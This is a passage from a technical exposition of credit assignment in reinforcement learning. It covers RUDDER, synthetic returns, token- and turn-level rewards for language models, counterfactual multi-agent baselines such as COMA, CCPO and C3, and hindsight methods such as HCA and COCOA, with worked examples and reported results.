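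If every observation shows whether the agent is holding the key, the network can predict the return from the last observation without storing anything, so the step that took the key gets no reward. The paper calls this "explaining away". Feeding the network the differences between consecutive observations fixes this, because the key then shows up only at the moment the agent takes it.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that TD learning corrects its bias exponentially slowly as the delay grows, and that with full returns, a late reward can add noise to exponentially many estimates. In the ten-step chain, for example, TD learning had moved the prediction for state 1 by only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, after ten episodes.

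Their experiments show a large but not quite exponential advantage. In a task called The Choice, only the first action matters, and random later events add noise to the final reward. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed.

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Full returns | Q-learning with eligibility traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
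| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

Q-learning took 2.6 times as long to learn at a delay of 20 as at a delay of 10, and 4.6 times as long at 30. Exponential growth would have made it 6.7 times as long at 30. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay.

The researchers also compared RUDDER with shaping on a task called Trace-Back, where the right first two moves bring an immediate reward of −50 and a reward of 150 at the end. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes. Ordinary potential-based shaping needed at least 170,000 with each of three potentials, and the best variant of shaping needed about 36,000. The researchers excluded learning from full returns, which they say would solve the task very quickly.

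The RUDDER paper compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, running each version three times. PPO with RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and PPO alone on 23. RUDDER did better on all four games that the paper singled out for their delayed rewards. For example, it raised the score from 56 to 192 in Bowling and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. But in Gopher the score fell from 102,916 to 23,367, and in Hero it halved because RUDDER's network gave credit to steps that hadn't earned any. An agent that already gets its rewards promptly has little to gain from a second network, which can make mistakes.

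### Linking a reward to a memory

RUDDER's network has to carry the key in its memory through the whole run. Temporal Value Transport, the method that Hung and colleagues introduced along with Key-to-Door, lets the agent look it up instead. The agent saves a record of every step and learns to retrieve the records that help it predict its rewards. At the door, the useful record is the one from the key room. When the agent retrieves a record strongly enough, the algorithm adds a share of the value it now predicts to the reward of the step it has just remembered:

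rₜ ← rₜ + α w V(sₜ′₊₁)

Here t is the remembered step, t′ is the step at which the agent retrieved it, w is the strength of the match and α is a discount of about 0.9. This excludes the reward from the apples, because the value predicted at the door covers only later rewards. In the first room, the variance of the learning target was almost a hundred times lower than that of the full return. The agent learned to fetch the key, which the other agents in the test did not do reliably.

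The method also worked when the early step gathered information. In one task, the agent could first touch three objects to find out which were good. It then collected apples for 30 seconds before having to pick up only the good objects. With Temporal Value Transport, it usually touched all three. Without it, the agent touched about one and otherwise went to the same corner every time. Hung and colleagues call the method a heuristic, and it has no guarantee like the one for shaping. A memory that the agent retrieves for no good reason also earns a bonus, and on one ordinary task the agent did slightly worse with the method than without it.

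*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* replaces the retrieval with a regression. A network learns to explain each reward as a contribution from the current state plus contributions from all earlier ones:

rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × (c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁))

The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and makes past states count where they matter, such as at the door. Once the network has learned c, the agent gets c(s) as an extra reward as soon as it enters state s. In Key-to-Door, c spiked when the agent took the key and stayed near zero for the rest of the run, and the agent learned to open the door consistently.

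The method can credit several earlier steps for one reward, so it also works when rewards arrive as a single total. In one test, an agent had 20 chances to catch a falling ball and learned how many it had caught only at the end. It caught all 20 with synthetic returns, compared with an average of 13 without them. In the Atari game Skiing, where the penalties for missed gates arrive at the end, the best run reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with the previous record of 43.5 billion. Other runs did much worse, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

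### Versions for language models

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the same idea to a chatbot's response without training anything new. A reward model normally scores a complete response. RED also has it score every unfinished version, and pays each token the change in the score:

reward for token t = R(prompt, tokens up to t) − R(prompt, tokens up to t − 1)

In the paper's example, a model is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and its whole response scores 0.8. Most of that reward goes to the opening "Yes". If training uses full returns, the rewards from each token onward add up to the final score minus the score of the text before that token, so RED amounts to subtracting a baseline. With λ below 1, RED also changes how much credit reaches early tokens, because "Yes" gets its reward at once instead of a decayed share of a later one.

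Li and colleagues used PPO to train three models to answer questions, with and without RED. The reward model's scores rose for all three. GPT-4 also compared each model's responses before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | PPO: wins / losses | PPO with RED: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |

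RED made a large difference for the oldest model. For the other two, wins and losses rose by about the same amount, so GPT-4's judgements showed no clear improvement despite the higher reward scores. RED still beat ordinary training when the researchers added random noise to each token's reward while keeping the total fixed. Their reward model learned from finished responses, so its scores for partial sentences may already be imprecise. The researchers say RED can't accurately reward whole steps of reasoning.

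For agents that act over many turns, SPA-RL (2025) trains a separate network to score each turn, and the scores for a run must add up to its final reward. *T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead measures progress by the number of turns left. A ready-made prediction model estimates this number for a new run, using states from successful past runs, where the number is known. A turn earns credit for reducing the estimate. If a shopping agent's search cuts the estimate from eight turns to five, the search earns a raw credit of 3.

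T2SPO rescales this credit and adds it to the signal from GRPO, which compares the final rewards of several runs at the same task. GRPO alone provides no signal when all those runs succeed or all fail, but T2SPO can still assign different credit to different turns. A model of 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO completed 72.8% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. It did better with T2SPO, and better still with GiGPO, which compares different actions taken from the same state and reached 86.7%. T2SPO's credit starts out as potential-based shaping, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds after the rescaling and other adjustments.

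For mathematical reasoning, *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) sets the potential by probing the model partway through a solution to measure its confidence and check whether its answer is already correct. This reveals when the model goes from a right answer to a wrong one, or keeps checking an answer it has already reached. The probe needs answers in a fixed format, so it doesn't yet work for free-form text.

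### Informative steps and causal steps

A prediction can change because the agent did something useful or because new information arrived. Suppose the network predicts a 0.5 chance of success before a coding agent edits a function and runs the tests. If the network can't distinguish a correct edit from an incorrect one, its prediction stays at 0.5 after the edit and rises to 1 when the tests pass. Running the tests then earns a reward of 0.5 and the edit earns nothing, although the edit decided the outcome.

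The total reward is still correct, and the proof that redistribution preserves the best policy depends only on that total. But RUDDER reduces noise by ignoring later rewards, which is safe only if the predictions are good enough. An algorithm that uses only the immediate reward never learns that the edit mattered. Adding up all the later rewards would fix this but bring back the noise.

Correlations can also lead the network to credit the wrong step. Suppose the key hangs beside the left exit of the first room, so agents that take the key usually leave by that exit, and the network's input doesn't include the key. Leaving by the left exit then raises the network's prediction. If training relies on the reward for that increase, the agent learns to use the left exit whether or not it has the key. Synthetic returns have a related problem when several states predict the same reward, because the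 method doesn't determine which of them gets the credit.

Zhang's survey of credit assignment in language models distinguishes predictive credit from causal credit. To measure causal credit, a researcher restores the exact situation that preceded an action, substitutes a different action, continues both runs under the same rules and compares the returns. Critics, AI judges and process reward models give only predictive credit unless someone checks them against such a comparison.

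Records of past runs may not be enough to show which action is better, however many there are. Zhang proves this with a small example, which we can picture as a server with a hidden setting that is on half the time. The agent uses command A whenever the setting is on and command B whenever it is off, and it always succeeds. It may be that A always works and B works only when the setting is off, so A is better. Or it may be that B always works and A works only when the setting is on, so B is better. The logs would be identical in both cases.

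Shapley-based methods compare outcomes with and without each step, which is meant to bring them closer to causal credit. Most methods in this section don't make that comparison. Schubert (2022) notes in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* that even synthetic returns, which can link a reward to any earlier state, give credit only to actions the agent took.

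## Counterfactual baselines for agents that share a reward

When several agents share one reward, each agent's return also depends on what its teammates did. Suppose two agents each choose at random between a good and a bad action. A good choice by the first adds 1 to the team's reward, and a good choice by the second adds 100, so the average reward is 50.5. In one run, the first agent chooses well and the second chooses badly, so the team gets 1. Subtracting the average as a baseline gives both agents −49.5, and training discourages the first agent's good choice.

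A counterfactual baseline for the first agent keeps the second agent's bad choice fixed and varies only the first agent's choice. The team's reward would be either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, so the first agent scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.

| First agent | Second agent | Team reward | Score for both, baseline 50.5 | First agent's counterfactual score | Second agent's counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
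| Good | Good | 101 | +50.5 | +0.5 | +50 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | −49.5 | +0.5 | −50 |
| Bad | Good | 100 | +49.5 | −0.5 | +50 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | −50.5 | −0.5 | −50 |

The ordinary baseline still gives the correct update on average. With the one-parameter policy from the key example, the first agent's average update is 0.25 under either baseline, but the variance is 625 with the ordinary baseline and zero with the counterfactual one. With the ordinary baseline, it takes 10,000 runs for the standard error to fall to the size of the average update. The second agent learns easily with either baseline, because its own choice accounts for nearly all of the reward. For the first agent, the second agent's choice is like the value of the apples in Key-to-Door, except that the training algorithm has access to each agent's choice.

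The algorithm can use this information even if the agents can't. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes the most common arrangement for such teams, known as centralized training for decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm may use everything it knows, including the full state and all the agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it can observe. A baseline is needed only during training, so it can depend on information that the agents never get.

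### Difference rewards and aristocrat utility

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed two versions of this comparison in the early 2000s, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) describe in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. Let a be the list of all the agents' actions, aᵢ the action of agent i, and a₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else. A difference reward compares the team's reward with what it would have been if agent i had taken some default action cᵢ:

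Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's immediate reward by the same amount. With the bad choice as the default, the first agent in the example gets a difference reward of 1 for choosing well and 0 for choosing badly, whatever the second agent does.

Choosing the default action can be difficult. Suppose two robots are carrying a table. Walking quickly earns the team 11, walking slowly earns 10, and dropping the table earns -100. If the default for each robot is to let go, walking quickly gets a difference reward of 111 and walking slowly gets 110. These rewards rank the two speeds correctly, but both are so high that training strongly reinforces whichever speed the robot happens to choose, which is the committal behaviour that a low baseline causes. A default of walking slowly would give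 much more useful rewards of 1 and 0, but many tasks have no such natural default.

The aristocrat utility avoids the choice by averaging over the agent's own policy:

Uᵢ = r(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | s) r(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′)), summed over agent i's possible actions a′

If the robot walks quickly half the time, walks slowly half the time and never lets go, its scores are +0.5 and −0.5.

This causes a different problem for methods that learn the value of each action and then pick the best one. These methods base the policy on the learned utilities, and changing the policy changes the utilities they are trying to learn. If the first agent in the opening example starts choosing well 90% of the time, the utility of a good choice falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though a good choice still adds 1 to the reward. According to Foerster and colleagues, earlier work mostly used default actions because of this problem.

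Both versions also require knowing what the reward would have been in a situation that didn't happen. A designer who knows the reward function can calculate it, and a simulator that can return to an earlier state can replay the step with another action. Each agent needs its own replay, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the team.

### COMA

Foerster and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, designed COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), an actor-critic method, to make the aristocrat comparison without a simulator. Each agent's policy uses that agent's own history of observations and actions, hᵢ. A single central critic, used only during training, estimates Q(s, a), the return the team can expect from state s when the agents take the actions in a.

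A central critic doesn't solve the problem by itself. If it estimated only V(s), every agent would learn from the same TD error, and the first agent in the example would still get a negative score for its good choice. COMA gives each agent a separate advantage:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The sum again runs over agent i's possible actions. In the two-agent example, Q is the team's reward, and the formula gives the counterfactual scores in the table. In longer tasks, Q also includes later rewards. The teammates' actions stay fixed only for the current step, so the estimate still accounts for how they respond afterwards.

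Computing all these values could take too long. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 possible joint actions, so a network with one output for each would be impractical to train. COMA's critic instead takes the teammates' actions as part of its input and has one output for each of agent i's actions, so it needs only ten outputs. One forward pass gives every Q-value in agent i's formula, and the algorithm can process all five agents as one batch.

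The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because agent i's baseline doesn't depend on aᵢ: the agents choose at the same time, each from its own policy. The separate baselines that Wu and colleagues gave to the parts of one action leave the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason.

This leaves Q(s, a) multiplied by each agent's log-probability gradient. Because the agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their log-probabilities. Adding up the agents' updates therefore gives the ordinary policy gradient for a single agent that controls the whole team. Foerster and colleagues conclude that COMA converges to a local optimum under the usual assumptions for actor-critic methods, including that the policies change slowly enough for the critic to track them.

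The result does not guarantee an unbiased gradient, because the first term of the advantage, Q(s, a), also comes from the critic and may be wrong. The argument also fails if a teammate can see agent i's action before choosing its own. If one agent gives advice and another follows it, for example, holding the second agent's action fixed would hide the effect of the advice, and the adviser would get no credit.

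### The StarCraft tests

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. Every agent received the same reward, which was the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus 10 points for each enemy killed. Winning added 200 points plus the team's remaining health.

The researchers made the game harder by letting each unit see only as far as its weapons could reach. They tested a simple hand-written rule that tells units to move into range and attack one enemy at a time. In battles between teams of five marines, the rule won 98% of the time with a full view of the map and 66% with the restricted view.

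"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" compares COMA with several simpler methods, with 35 runs of each. In the independent versions, each agent's critic used only what that agent could observe. Another method used the TD error from a central critic that estimated V(s). The method closest to COMA also used a central Q critic but subtracted V(s) instead of the counterfactual baseline. The table gives average win rates at the end of training.

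| Battle | Independent critics (better of two) | Central V critic | Central Q critic, V(s) as baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 67% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 65% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 36% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

COMA had the highest average win rate of the learning methods in all four battles. Replacing V(s) with the counterfactual baseline raised the win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points, although the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in all but the wraith battle. Moving from independent critics to a central one usually made a larger difference than changing the baseline. In the hardest battle, the hand-written rule beat COMA's average by 16 points, and COMA's best run, at 65%, only just beat the rule.

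COMA also trained more steadily than the method with a central V critic. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which makes COMA's advantages shrink towards zero as an agent settles on one action.

For larger teams, the researchers found that the main obstacle was exploration. A counterfactual baseline doesn't help much with this, because it changes one agent's action at a time. Suppose two agents have to push a car together. The team gets 10 if both push, minus 1 for each agent that pushes. If the teammate is pushing, joining in raises the reward by 9, but if it isn't, pushing alone lowers the reward by 1. When the teammate pushes with probability p, the average gain from pushing is

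9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

If both agents push less than 10% of the time, each correctly learns that pushing lowers the team's expected reward, and the team gets stuck at a reward of zero. COMA's convergence proof allows local optima like this one.

### Learning the reward instead of the return

COMA's baseline requires accurate Q-values for every action an agent might take, including actions it almost never tries. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argue that a critic can't reliably learn these by bootstrapping from its own changing predictions. Their critic-free method, Dr.Reinforce, computes the aristocrat utility from the reward function at every step, adds up the utilities from that step to the end of the episode, and uses the total in place of the return in REINFORCE. When the reward function is unknown, Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to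 predict the immediate reward. This is easier than learning Q because the target is a reward the team has actually received.

Castellini and colleagues used two tasks on a 10 × 10 grid, running each method ten times. In the first, a team of rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. With three rovers, both COMA and Dr.ReinforceR learned good policies. Both had trouble with larger teams, but Dr.ReinforceR did better than COMA at every size. Dr.Reinforce, which had the exact reward function, kept performing well as teams grew.

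In the second task, predators had to stay close to a prey that moved at random. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than both independent agents using plain REINFORCE and a method that used a central Q critic without the counterfactual baseline. Errors in COMA's critic may explain this. The critic underestimated most values in the predator task and overestimated most of them in the rover task, and the counterfactual baseline depends on several of these estimates at once. The researchers had tuned the learning rates with only three agents, so poor settings may account for some of the decline in larger teams.

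The order of results in the StarCraft battles therefore doesn't hold in every setting, and a counterfactual baseline from a poor critic can be worse than no baseline.

The proof in Dr.Reinforce that the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged incorrectly assumes that the whole subtracted sum is independent of the agent's current action. The action affects which states come later, and therefore which rewards the algorithm subtracts. In any later state, good or bad, the aristocrat utility averages to zero over the agent's choices, so later utilities contribute nothing to the average update. The agent therefore learns only from the immediate effect of its action on the reward.

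In Key-to-Door, taking the key has no immediate effect on the reward, and the agent makes no choices about the apples or the door. Every utility is therefore zero, and Dr.Reinforce would learn nothing about the key. The grid tasks may have hidden this weakness because a good move often raises the reward immediately, for example by bringing a rover closer to a landmark. COMA avoids the problem because it compares Q-values, which include later rewards.

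### Removing one agent from a language-model team

Language models can also work as a team. One might plan a solution and another carry it out. The agents usually take turns, and each reads what the others have written. COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed, which doesn't suit this arrangement because a plan affects the answer only through the agent that reads it. There are also far too many possible messages to average over.

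Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, remove an agent instead. Their method, CCPO, trains a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that reads it and gives the final answer. For each question, the Solver also answers without seeing the Thinker's message. The Thinker's raw credit is the difference between the two results:

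Δ = R(with the Thinker) − R(Solver alone)

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the Thinker gets +1 when its message turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it does the opposite, and 0 when the message doesn't change the result. Under a shared reward, a Thinker that writes nothing useful still gets full credit whenever the Solver succeeds.

The baseline is valid if the Solver's solo result doesn't depend on the message the Thinker wrote in the current run. CCPO meets this condition by sampling the solo answer separately, from the question alone. CCPO can't compute a baseline for the Solver by removing it, because no agent would be left to answer. Instead, it trains the Solver on a weighted mix of the team and solo scores, with more weight on the team score if the Thinker has recently been helpful.

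A valid baseline can still add noise. Li and colleagues show that subtracting the solo result reduces variance if that result is, on average, closer to the best possible baseline than zero is. A single solo attempt is a crude baseline because it is either 0 or 1. Suppose the team and the Solver alone each succeed with probability p, and all messages have the same squared gradient. The average squared score, which determines the variance, is p without a baseline and 2p(1 − p) with a solo attempt subtracted.

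| Success rate | No baseline | One solo attempt | Success rate as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

On questions the team usually gets wrong, subtracting one solo attempt makes the updates noisier.

CCPO rescales this difference using running averages, compresses it to a value between −1 and 1, and then compares it with the average for several runs on the same question. The last step removes much of the reason for having a counterfactual, because the solo attempt doesn't depend on the Thinker's message and so can't change how the messages for one question rank on average. GRPO makes the same comparison within each question using only the shared reward. For example, if the Solver always gets a question right with or without help, the Thinker's final score is zero under both methods.

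The experiments gave mixed results. Li and colleagues trained teams on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared CCPO with a shared reward, using GRPO for both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two test sets, MATH500 and the 2023 AMC mathematics competition.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC 2023, shared | AMC 2023, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
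| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did slightly better than the shared reward on MATH500 with all four models, but each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation. With a different training algorithm, GSPO, the shared reward did better for one model, OLMo 3 7B, by 87.0% to 84.4% on MATH500. Removing the Thinkers from three of the trained teams lowered MATH500 accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 points, so there was little credit to assign.

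### Replaying one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, keep every agent in the team and change only one message. Their method, C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation), records everything the team has written up to a certain point. From that context, the agent whose turn it is writes several alternative messages, and the rest of the team finishes the task one or more times after each. An alternative's value is the average final reward of its continuations, and its baseline is the average value of the other alternatives.

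Suppose a planner writes two plans for a mathematics problem and a second agent writes four answers based on each. If three of the answers based on plan A and one of those based on plan B are correct, the plans have values of 0.75 and 0.25. Plan A scores +0.5 and plan B scores −0.5. The second agent can respond differently to each plan, because its response is part of the plan's effect. This comparison restores the situation and replaces one action, which is the test for causal credit in Zhang's survey.

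The replay is exact only if "the trace is the state", in the words of the paper's title, meaning that the saved record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, any memory contents, and decisions about which agent goes next. Random components are allowed as long as each replay draws them afresh from the same distribution. But if an agent has edited a file or bought something on a website, restoring the text of the conversation doesn't undo it, and the guarantee no longer holds. The alternatives must also be independent samples from the same policy, and the number of continuations for each can't depend on how well those continuations turn out.

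When these conditions hold, C3 estimates each message's advantage without bias, whereas CCPO's raw difference measures the message's benefit over having no Thinker. Suppose the team succeeds 70% of the time on a question, the Solver alone succeeds 50% of the time, and a particular message leads to success 60% of the time. The message then scores +0.1 against the Solver alone, but −0.1 against what the Thinker usually writes. Both baselines give the same average gradient, so Li and colleagues are right to call theirs unbiased in that sense. Chen and colleagues call the gap between the two scores a bias because they aim to measure the advantage. The gap is the same for every message the agent might write at that point, so it doesn't affect how those messages rank, but it does matter when comparing credit across agents or across points in a run.

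Chen and colleagues also checked whether C3's scores were accurate. At each test point in a two-agent team, they ranked four alternative messages using 16 fresh continuations of each. C3's ranking, from four separate continuations per message, had an average correlation of 0.69 with this reference. Two such references correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the limit that the noise allowed. A learned critic that predicted the value of each message reached 0.29, and training it on up to four times as much data didn't close the gap. However, the critic can score a new message without running the rest of the team, which C3 has to do every time.

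The noise in C3's scores depends on the number of runs at each point and not directly on the number of agents. If an algorithm divides B continuations equally among n alternatives, and the reward after a given message has variance σ², the variance of each score due to the continuations is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

With two alternatives, eight continuations and a 50% chance of success, the predicted variance is 0.125, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.35. In six kinds of team with between two and ten messages per run, the measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value.

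Larger teams still make credit harder to measure, because the first message often matters less. The researchers split the continuations at the first message into two halves and compared the rankings from each. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.16 in a chain of three and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The first agent in the longest chain only restated the problem, and most restatements were about equally good. A fixed budget adds to the difficulty, because eight alternatives spread over five messages come to fewer than two each, so some messages would have nothing to compare with.

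Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team built on Qwen3-4B. C3 generated two plans for each problem and four answers to each plan. They compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. Both generated eight separate plans for each problem, with one answer each. With a limit of 512 tokens per message, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO, averaged over five training runs. On GSM8K, an easier test, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%.

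The gain was much smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens, where the untrained team already scored 88.5% on MATH500. C3 raised this to 89.5% and MAPPO to 88.9%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% partway through training and then collapsed to 1.9%. Much of C3's eight-point lead under the shorter limit may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. C3's gain was larger on AMC 2023, where it raised the score from 75.8% to 81.1% and MAPPO raised it to 78.3%. Each of these results comes from a single trained model.

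C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in this setting, even though it replays part of every run. C3 generates ten messages per problem (two plans and eight answers), while eight separate runs of a two-agent team would generate sixteen.

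## Counterfactual baselines that separate skill from luck

In the simplified Key-to-Door task, all the noise left by the ordinary baseline of 55.5 comes from the apples. Their value isn't available to the agent when it decides about the key, but it is available to the training algorithm by the end of the run, so the algorithm can use different baselines for low-value and high-value apples.

| Run | Return | Baseline | Difference | Update |
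|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, apples worth 1 | 11 | 10.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Key, apples worth 10 | 101 | 100.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| No key, apples worth 1 | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| No key, apples worth 10 | 100 | 100.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

Every run now gives the exact gradient, so the variance falls from 506 to zero and one run is enough.

COMA does something similar with the actions of an agent's teammates, which the training algorithm records. For a single agent, the useful information is usually mixed into later observations, some of which are affected by the agent's own action.

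### What a baseline may know

Let φ be any piece of information from the run, including its later steps. For a given value of φ, a baseline b(s, φ) adds this to the average update:

b(s, φ) Σₐ P(a | s, φ) ∇log π(a | s)

If φ carries no information about the action, P(a | s, φ) equals π(a | s), and the sum is zero for the usual reason. The price of the apples meets this condition because it is random and doesn't depend on what the agent does about the key. It doesn't matter that the agent learns the price only later.

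The state of the door fails the test. A baseline that used both the price and the state of the door would predict all four returns exactly, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. If the baseline instead uses the price and a clue that is right 75% of the time about whether the agent took the key, the average update falls from 0.25 to 0.19, and more data won't correct the shortfall.

Leaks can be hard to spot. If fetching the key left the agent time to collect only nine apples, the baseline could still safely use the reward per apple, but the total reward from apples would reveal the agent's choice.

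Mesnard and colleagues describe the aim as separating skill from luck. In their example, a girl who is new in town plays football badly, but her team wins because a teammate she has never met is very good. An ordinary baseline is calculated for an average teammate, so the win reinforces her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for the teammate's strength would have predicted the win.

### Judging an action by what came after it

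Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turn the usual prediction around. A value function starts from an action and predicts what will follow. Their method, HCA, starts from something that happened later and estimates how likely it is that the agent had taken a particular action. If the run later reaches state y, Bayes' rule gives

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

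where h is the probability of the earlier action given y. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the chance of reaching y, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled that chance. The advantage is then

A(sₜ, a) = r(sₜ, a) − r̄(sₜ) + E[Σₖ γᵏ (h(a | sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ) / π(a | sₜ) − 1) rₜ₊ₖ], summed over k ≥ 1

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and r̄(s) is its average under the policy. Any later reward whose ratio is 1 drops out.

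In the key example, the agent takes the key half the time, and the door opens only in runs where it did. When the door opens, h for taking the key is 1 and the ratio is 2, so the door's reward counts as +1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. If the agent's observations in the apple room don't show whether it has the key, the ratio there is 1 and the apples add nothing to the update. The update is 0.5 when the door opens and 0 when it doesn't, so it averages 0.25 with a variance of only 0.0625.

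HCA also updates the actions that the agent didn't take. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a chain of states, each offering a shortcut to the goal. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, HCA estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately than the standard method. In a second task, the first choice decided the final reward, but the states in between looked the same either way. HCA performed best when the rewards along the way were noisy, while bootstrapping failed and learning from full returns got worse as the researchers added noise.

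Training a network to estimate h is ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded action as the label, but the correct h changes whenever the policy does. Schubert found that the learned estimate has trouble tracking these changes. Suppose the policy has come to take the key 90% of the time, but the network still gives a probability of 0.5 in the apple room. The ratio is then 0.56 instead of 1, so in a rich run the apples contribute −44 to the credit for taking the key, even though taking it had no effect on them.

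With perfect hindsight probabilities, HCA clearly beat the standard method on all of Schubert's tasks. Building the current policy into the estimate, an idea from *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021), also helped. The network then only has to learn how the later state changes the odds.

A second version of HCA conditions on the whole return G instead of a later state, and multiplies G by 1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G). The proof that this is unbiased requires that every possible return can follow any action. The example with the key violates this condition because a return of 11 occurs only with the key. The average update there is 0.125, half the correct value.

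*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates h for language-model agents by including the outcome in a language model's prompt. However, Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution.

### Would the reward have come anyway?

HCA did well in the key example only because the apple room looked the same with and without the key. If the screen showed what the agent was carrying, every state in the apple room would reveal the earlier choice. The ratio would then be 2 for the action the agent took and 0 for the other, so the apples would count in full. The updates would match those of REINFORCE without a baseline, and the variance would return to 1,276.

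*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens whenever each sequence of actions leads to a different state. Camera images and other detailed observations come close to meeting this condition. The agent needs the detail to act well, but the detail also makes nearly every past action look necessary for reaching the exact state that followed.

Their method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), measures whether an action made the reward more likely, and ignores which state the reward came in. It replaces the later state with a "rewarding outcome" u, which can be the size of the reward or a learned description of the object that gave it. The contribution of an action is

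w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

The apples come whether or not the agent takes the key, so their contribution is zero even if the screen shows the key. The door's contribution is +1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it, and the variance returns to 0.0625.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the gradient is unbiased if the contributions are exact and u contains everything needed to predict the reward. For a simplified case with one early decision and rewards only at the end, they also prove that the variance is lowest when u is the reward alone. Adding detail to u can only raise the variance, at most to that of REINFORCE.

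The contributions can be harder to learn if u is only the size of the reward, though. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, and so does a low-value apple. Given a reward of 1, the probability that the agent took the key is 6/11, or about 0.55, and a network needs many runs to distinguish that from 0.5. Describing the object in u avoids this problem, because an open door always means that the agent took the key. The researchers found this crucial when different objects give the same reward.

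In tests on a version of Key-to-Door in which the agent moves along a line, COCOA continued to perform well as the distance between the key and the door increased, while HCA and the standard methods got worse.

### Learning a baseline from the rest of the run

Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), the method that Mesnard and colleagues tested on their high-variance Key-to-Door, learns a baseline like the one in the opening table. One network reads the whole run and condenses it into a set of numbers Φ, and another predicts the return from the state and Φ together. The policy learns from

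G − V(s, Φ)

This is unbiased if Φ is independent of the action given the state. HCA keeps information that depends on the action and corrects for it with a ratio, while CCA tries to remove that information.

Under the independence condition, Mesnard and colleagues prove that

E[(G − V(s, Φ))²] ≤ E[(G − V(s))²]

Each side equals the average of G² minus the average squared baseline. V(s) is the average of V(s, Φ) over the possible values of Φ. Numbers that vary have a larger average square than a constant with the same mean. This step is printed with the inequality reversed in the paper's appendix, but the theorem is correct. In the key example, the average squared difference falls from 2,025.25 to 0.25.

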